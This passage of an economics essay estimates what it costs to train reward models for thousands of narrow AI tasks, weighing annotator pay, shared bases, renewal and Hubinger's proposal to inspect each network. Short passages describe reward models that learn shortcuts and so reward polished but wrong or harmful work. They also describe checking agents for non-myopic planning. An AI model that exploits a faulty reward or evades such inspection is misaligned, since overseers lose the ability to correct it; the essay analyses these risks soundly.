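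Adapting a reward model to new people may take less feedback than adapting it to new tasks. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the groups used for training and 69.6% on the held-out group. The 2.8-point loss is small, but at the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured for summaries, it is about what a developer would lose by having a sixth as much data. The annotators had also passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so they were probably more alike than the customers of a finished product.

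### When feedback does not carry over

Meta tested two public reward models on its own comparisons, and they did little better than guessing, or worse. Open Assistant's model was right on 53.8% of the helpfulness pairs and 53.4% of the safety pairs, and SteamSHP-XL was right on 52.8% and 43.8%. The comparisons were difficult, since Meta's own reward models reached only about 64%, but the public models had lost most of their ability to tell good answers from bad.

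SteamSHP-XL was right on 75.7% of pairs in Stanford's preference dataset but only 34.2% in Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, where it did worst. About two-thirds of the time there, it picked the answer that people had rejected. Training an agent with it as the reward model could have made the agent increasingly harmful.

One likely reason for such failures is that a reward model learns a shortcut that works on familiar data. Liu and colleagues used RM-Bench, a test that separates an answer's content from its style. An older Skywork model was right on 88.9% of the easy pairs but only 42.1% of the hard ones, where the worse answer had the more attractive style. The new 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% and 86.5%, so better data can reduce this weakness. But the smallest new model still fell from 90.3% to 54.8%. A small reward model may therefore seem ready for a new task but misjudge work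 that is polished and wrong.

Pooling can also lead reward models to learn shortcuts. When Liu and colleagues mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences, the models tended to learn superficial features such as the format of the text. The same could easily happen if a developer combined tasks with different standards, such as news summaries that should leave out detail and contract reviews that must not.

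InstructGPT had trouble with requests unlike those in its training data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about the benefits. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few training prompts had contained false assumptions. But InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. The published examples used hand-picked prompts, and this ability may have come more from the model's original training on web text than from the reward model.

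Covering more tasks doesn't help much if few of them are tasks customers want. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a large public collection of language tasks. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to this model's 78% of the time. FLAN consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. FLAN contains examples to imitate rather than comparisons, but a reward model trained on comparisons pooled from many tasks could have the same problem.

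Prior training can even hinder learning on a new task. In one of Hejna and Sadigh's tests with human feedback, a robot had to close a door. The pre-trained reward model encouraged it to grasp the handle first, but PEBBLE made progress without this guidance, probably because slamming an arm into the door also closes it. Hejna and Sadigh expect a new reward model to do better than an adapted one on tasks very different from the earlier ones.

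The break-even formula can allow for these failures. Let p be the share of tasks for which the shared base turns out to be useless. If the developer discovers this after paying for the top-up and then trains a separate reward model, the average cost per task is d + p·c, and the break-even number becomes

T = F / [(1 − p)c − d]

With the earlier numbers and a failure rate of 50%, sharing breaks even at 125 tasks instead of 56. At 90% it never breaks even, because the 200 comparisons spent on each top-up cancel the average saving. Sharing can therefore be worthwhile even at a high failure rate, provided the developer notices the failures.

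Detecting these losses takes more comparisons. If a reward model is right on 65 of 100 test pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 56% to 74%, a range too wide to reveal a 7-point loss like the one between Meta's two reward models. With 1,000 test pairs, the number Meta set aside from each batch, the margin shrinks to about 3 points either way, but that is five times as many pairs as the top-up in the example. A separate reward model needs the same test, so the break-even number stays the same, but d can't fall much below the cost of checking that the adaptation worked.

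### Sharing a reward model between narrow systems

According to Hubinger, narrow systems have the advantage of relying less on generalisation that may be "shaky or even malign". But sharing a reward model between tasks saves money only if judgements about one task carry over to another, so a developer who shared one to cut costs would again be relying on generalisation.

A developer could share one reward model across tasks and still keep each agent narrow. An agent that reviews leases would halt if given a medical record, even if its reward model had been trained on medical records. This limits where the agent can do damage, but it doesn't correct a reward model that misjudges leases. Leike and colleagues considered unfamiliar situations more dangerous for the reward model than for the agent, because further training can sometimes repair an agent if the reward model is sound. Further training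 with a faulty reward model reinforces the behavior it wrongly rewards.

If a thousand reward models share a base, a flaw in that base could affect all thousand tasks, whereas a flaw in a separately trained model affects only one. But people could inspect a single base much more thoroughly than a thousand separate models. They would still have to check each adapted version, because the additional training for each task changes the network.

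In practice, separate reward models already share much of their training. Meta started both of its reward models from its chat models, so that they would keep what the chat models had learned. Otherwise, a reward model for language would have to learn the language itself from the comparisons, and a few thousand would be far too few. Training a reward model for a narrow task at any reasonable price therefore depends on some generalisation from other data.

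The developer can choose how much further to rely on the shared base. For work where mistakes do little harm, 200 comparisons and a test may be enough. For medical or legal work, a cautious developer might use the shared base only as a starting point and buy nearly as many comparisons as for a separate reward model. If each task needed 1,800 added comparisons, sharing would save money only with more than 500 such tasks.

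## The total for thousands of separate rewards

A developer who shares nothing between tasks has to buy a full set of comparisons for each one. Suppose a task needs 5,000 comparisons, the number used to teach GPT-2 a style of writing, and one person judges each pair. Annotators' pay comes to about $36 per task at the price per comparison in the Atari experiments, $12,900 if each comparison takes five minutes at $31 an hour, and $555,000 if each takes an expert an hour at $111.

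| Comparison | One task | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two game clips | $36 | $36,000 | $360,000 |
| Two long chatbot answers | $12,900 | $12.9 million | $129 million |
| Two professional documents | $555,000 | $555 million | $5.55 billion |

These totals come from multiplication, not from any developer's accounts, and they include only pay. If the supplier takes a 33% margin and a tenth of the work is rejected, the buyer pays 1.66 times that pay, so 1,000 expert tasks would cost about $920 million. Sacra's figures for Mercor's payouts give a similar range of $790 million to $925 million, before accounting for rejected work.

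A leading laboratory could afford $920 million, which is close to what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year. Ten thousand expert tasks would cost $9.2 billion, more than willdepue's estimate of $7 billion a year for all spending on outside data suppliers. Gold (2026) reports in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* that a PitchBook analyst thinks the industry is worth at least $17 billion. That could mean annual sales or the value of the companies, but $17 billion is less than twice the cost of the 10,000 tasks.

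### How many tasks there are

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, offers a rough count of the kinds of work people do. It describes each job in short statements, such as "Supervise legal assistants" for lawyers. O\*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 of them in the August 2026 release. A separate reward for each statement would cost $243 million in pay at the chatbot price and $10.5 billion at the expert price. A reward for each of the 923 occupations would cost $512 million at the expert price.

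Many entries are too broad to count as one task. In Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (a study of how much American work the standard AI tests cover), one of the 22 entries for lawyers covers wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts. A will and a patent application have to meet different standards, and drafting a lease is different from reviewing one, so this entry could easily need a dozen rewards. Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal problems that Mercor built with the legal AI company Harvey, divides legal work into 24 practice areas. If each of the 22 entries needed a separate reward in each practice area, legal work alone would need 528 rewards, though many of those combinations would make no sense.

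Other features of the list make the count too high. O\*NET ties each entry to one occupation, so a task such as supervising staff can appear many times in slightly different words. Mercor found that one test problem could match several entries, which also suggests overlap. Much of the list describes physical work or work that people may not want to hand over, such as presenting evidence in court. O\*NET also marks some entries as supplemental because they are less relevant or less important to the job, and a developer could leave these out.

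The number of tasks depends on how finely the developer has to divide the work, which nobody can determine from a list of jobs. For a developer who wants narrow systems to cover most office work, 1,000 tasks is a reasonable low figure and 10,000 is plausible. A developer who wants to automate a few valuable kinds of work may need only ten, at a total of $5.55 million in expert pay.

### Which assumption moves the total most

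The kind of judgement affects the total far more than anything else does, since the expert total is about 15,000 times the Atari total. Developers can't freely choose the easier kind, because contracts can't be made as easy to judge as game clips. But a real collection of tasks would be mixed, and a few hard ones would account for most of the cost. If 100 of 1,000 tasks needed an expert's hour per comparison and the other 900 needed five minutes at ordinary pay, the total would be $67 million, with 83% spent on the 100 hard tasks. Hard tasks would account for half of the total if they made up about one task in 44.

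The next table starts from 1,000 expert tasks and changes one thing at a time. The tasks share the hypothetical base of 100,000 comparisons and each adds 200 more, with every comparison at the expert price.

| Change | Pay for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | $555 million |
| Three judges for each comparison | $1.67 billion |
| Annotators at $31 an hour | $155 million |
| 2,000 comparisons per task | $222 million |
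| 500 comparisons per task | $56 million |
| Ten minutes per comparison | $93 million |
| Shared base | $33 million |
| Shared base that fails on 10% of tasks | $89 million |
| Shared base that fails on 50% of tasks | $311 million |
| Machine labels, with 420 expert judgements per task as a check | $47 million |

Sharing saves the most, but its saving is also the easiest to lose. When the base fails on a task, the developer has to buy the full 5,000 comparisons, so a failure rate of only 10% nearly triples the total. The row for 500 comparisons assumes the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues achieved without human judges, so that saving is not a reliable basis for budgeting expert work.

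With machine labels, almost all of the $47 million pays for the experts who check them. At two cents each, the labels for all 1,000 tasks would cost $100,000. Long professional documents take more computing to read than chat messages, so each label could cost more, but even at $2 each the labels would cost only $10 million.

The cost of checking also limits how much the other methods can save. Testing each finished reward model on 400 new expert comparisons would measure its accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. For 1,000 tasks, this would cost $44 million, twice the cost of the 200 top-up comparisons for each task. Halving the top-up again would save $11 million of a combined $78 million.

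Making each judgement cheaper is probably the safest way to reduce the total. If an expert can judge one clause or section in ten minutes instead of an hour, the total falls to a sixth, and this doesn't depend on how much a network carries over from one task to another. The method suits work that divides into parts, but it can miss faults in the whole, since a legal brief can have sound sections and still make a poor argument.

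### Whether enough experts exist

One thousand expert tasks need 5 million hours of judgement. Mercor pays out about $4 million a day, which buys 36,000 hours at $111 an hour. The work would take everyone at Mercor about 139 days, or about 112 days at the $90 average on the company's November home page. Ten thousand tasks would take them three to four years.

No developer could hire the whole company, because its chief executive says demand is already three to four times supply. A developer that got a tenth of the company's hours would wait more than three years for the first 1,000 tasks.

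The supply of workers is growing, however. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Mercor paid more than 30,000 contractors a week a total of over $2 million a day, about half of what it paid later in the year. Dagens PS reports that its rival Surge AI has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, and that LinkedIn has been testing its own marketplace for AI training, with pay of up to $150 an hour. Many of these workers presumably have no professional licence.

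The May figures also imply that each contractor earns about $470 a week, or roughly five hours' pay at $90 an hour. With such short hours, a single specialised task is slow even when the total supply of contractors is large. If a developer finds 50 lawyers who know shipping contracts and each works five hours a week, 5,000 hours of judgement will take 20 weeks. A team trying to keep its lead over rivals may mind that delay more than the $555,000.

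### Set-up, renewal and inspection

Set-up makes up a larger share of the total when comparisons are cheap. At the invented figure of $20,000 per task used earlier, set-up for 1,000 tasks would cost $20 million, which is more than the cost of all the chatbot comparisons but less than 4% of the cost of the expert ones. Part of that money pays for agreeing on a standard. Gold describes Mercor's experts grading answers with a rubric that they write after consulting a team of others in their field. If six experts each spent ten hours on this, their pay would come to about $6,700 per task.

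Tasks that involve software may also need a simulated copy of it. At the prices Barber and Denain collected, separate copies for 1,000 tasks would cost a total of $20 million for simple websites and $300 million for products as complex as Slack. Tasks that use the same product can share a copy, so the total should be much lower. However, one laboratory researcher told them that many website copies have too many bugs to be useful, and a developer who buys one of those has to pay for a replacement.

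Feedback also goes out of date. If a developer replaces a share r of a task's comparisons each year and uses the system for Y years, the comparisons cost

c(1 + rY)

where c is the cost of the first set. Replacing 20% a year for five years doubles the bill, from $555 million to $1.11 billion for 1,000 expert tasks.

Jobs change at a noticeable rate. According to O\*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release updated task ratings for 205 occupations and lists of emerging tasks for 49. The emerging tasks are better evidence that the work itself has changed, since new ratings may reflect only a new survey. A change in the law can have a larger effect than either, because it may make the preferred answer in old comparisons wrong. New agents probably make new comparisons necessary sooner than new standards do, as Meta's weekly batches suggest.

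Inspection is the least certain cost. Under Hubinger's plan, people would examine both the reward model and the agent without help from either, so 1,000 tasks would mean inspecting 2,000 networks. They might check that the reward model only scores behaviour and does not search for ways to reach a goal. They might also check that the agent is myopic, meaning it does not choose actions for their effects beyond a set limit, which could be a single step or a whole episode. Hubinger thinks the check could be much harder for whole episodes, yet many useful tasks, such as negotiating a contract, depend on moves that bring benefits only several steps later.

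Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours on each network at $150 an hour. The inspections would then cost $12 million for 1,000 tasks, about as much as the chatbot comparisons, and would take 40 researchers a year of full-time work. Hubinger also wants people to give feedback on the reward model's internal workings while it trains, and five rounds of inspection would require 200 researchers for a year. A supplier can't fill these jobs from its pool of lawyers and doctors.

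If an inspection finds a fault, costs rise because the developer may have to start over with a new network. If each network has a one-in-five chance of failing, the developer needs 1.25 attempts on average. The developer may also have to discard some of the comparisons if they caused the fault.

### When a task repays its reward

A separate reward repays its cost when

v × u > C

Here C is the full cost for the task, u is the number of times anyone uses the system before it needs replacing, and v is how much more one use is worth than the best alternative, after running costs.

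A hypothetical lease review takes a lawyer an hour, which costs $111. An agent does it for $1 of computing, and the lawyer checks the result in ten minutes for $18.50. Each use saves $91.50, so a reward that cost $555,000 pays for itself after about 6,100 reviews, and one that cost $12,900 does so after 141. If competition forces the developer to pass half of the saving on to customers, the number of reviews required doubles in both cases.

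The best alternative to the narrow agent may be a general agent rather than a lawyer. If a general agent can already do the review and its work takes 20 minutes to check, the narrow agent saves only ten minutes of checking, or $18.50, per review. It then needs 30,000 reviews to repay $555,000. Every improvement in general agents raises this number, so a reward that was worth paying for when the work began may no longer be worth it when the comparisons are complete.

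Rare tasks don't recover the cost of their feedback unless each use is very valuable. A kind of lease that comes up 1,000 times over the life of the system would justify spending $91,500. That would pay for 824 expert comparisons, well below the minimum of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found. If the task used a shared base, it would need 200 top-up comparisons and 400 test comparisons. These would cost $66,600, which the task would recover after 728 uses. A task worth $10,000 per use would recover even $555,000 after 56 uses.

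Cheaper feedback may therefore increase the number of tasks worth covering more than it cuts total spending. Suppose people use the most common task 10 million times, the second most common 5 million times, and so on, with use inversely proportional to rank, and that each use saves $91.50. At $555,000 per reward, about the first 1,650 tasks repay their cost. At $66,600, about 13,700 do. A developer who covered every worthwhile task would spend about $915 million in both cases. The total would fall with the price only if use declined more steeply with rank.

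The makers of AI tests already seem to favour common and well-paid work. Mercor matched 29 tests to O\*NET and counted an entry as covered if at least five test problems corresponded to it. Only 924 of the 18,797 entries in O\*NET release 30.0 were covered. Coverage was more likely in occupations with a larger total wage bill. The tests covered lawyers' work heavily but barely covered the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, though AI could affect all three. Mercor chose the tests itself, used a language model for the matching and calls the results provisional. It also sells data that could fill the gaps. Still, the pattern matches the repayment rule's prediction, and developers of narrow rewards would probably leave the same jobs until last.

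### What a general agent saves

The developer of a general agent spreads the cost of training over every task the agent can do. A hypothetical $1 billion training run costs $1 million per task over 1,000 tasks and $100,000 per task over 10,000. This advantage is reduced because the developer of a narrow agent can start from a general model that someone else has already trained. But the resulting agent keeps abilities unrelated to its task, so its safety depends heavily on whether it actually halts outside its field.

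General agents also need graders. A set of 1,000 training problems at $500 each costs $500,000, nearly the same as 5,000 expert comparisons. A developer who bought a set for each of 1,000 tasks would spend $500 million. The general agent is cheaper only if training on some tasks improves its work on others. If problems from 200 tasks were enough for all 1,000, the total would fall to $100 million.

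The evidence for such transfer is mixed. One researcher told Barber and Denain that training problems should draw on shared skills. But the founder of a company that sells environments thought mathematics problems, though easy to make, transfer less well to other abilities. Laboratories are also buying problems in which agents file expense reports and update customer records, which suggests that they don't expect practice in mathematics and programming alone to teach office work.

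Hubinger also considers recursive reward modelling, a general version of reward modelling in which agents that people have already trained help them judge the next one. Its training competitiveness depends on whether reward modelling can teach one model a whole collection of poorly defined tasks, while the narrow plan needs it to work for only one task at a time. If the helpers cut an expert's hour to ten minutes, the $555 million would fall to $93 million, but the judgements would be only as reliable as the helpers.

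### Whether narrow systems can compete

Hubinger thought the main drawback of narrow systems was that each does only a limited kind of work. He therefore thought their ability to compete would depend on whether truly general systems were feasible in practice and necessary to the economy.

Companies have since begun selling general systems, which weakens the case for narrow ones, but general systems are still far from doing all specialised work well. On Harvey LAB, which grades finished legal work such as memos and marked-up contracts, the top score on Mercor's home page in November was 27.4%, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. There is room for a better lease reviewer, but this score doesn't show that 5,000 comparisons by lawyers would produce one.

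Hubinger's discussion of STEM AI, another limited system, suggests that narrow systems could matter without covering the whole economy. A model confined to science, engineering and mathematics could bring enormous benefits by solving a few problems, such as protein folding. If those benefits are the reason for building advanced AI, a developer may need only a handful of rewards, and their cost would be trivial. Hubinger objects that STEM AI could not help make later systems safe, because its own safety depends on never modelling people. Narrow reward modelling has no such restriction, so a developer could also buy rewards for safety research. But good safety research is hard to judge, so the human comparisons for those rewards might be among the most expensive.

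Hubinger refers readers to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) on whether the economy needs general systems. Drexler argues that AI could become highly capable as a collection of services, each built for a bounded task, without anyone having to build a general agent. AI services could also develop new services. If they do, the engineering cost of each additional narrow system should fall over time, and a customer could get broad abilities by combining many services.

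One reply is that automated development still needs human judgement. Services could write the instructions, pick the pairs and train the networks, but for a new kind of professional work, someone has to establish what good work is and check that the reward model has learned it. A test of 400 expert comparisons costs $44,400 per task however cheap the engineering becomes. Developers of general agents need tests too, but they can test a sample of tasks and accept the risk on the rest.

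Combining services also creates new work to judge. Buying an office building involves reviewing leases, estimating the price and calculating tax, and a clause in one lease can change both the price estimate and the tax. An agent trained only to review leases would not have learned to check for those effects. One thousand tasks form 499,500 pairs. If only 1% of those pairs needed a separate reward, the developer would have to buy nearly 5,000 more rewards, which would cost $2.8 billion at the expert price. Drexler's approach can avoid much of this cost by having people coordinate the services, but those people would have to be paid for every job instead of once for a reward.
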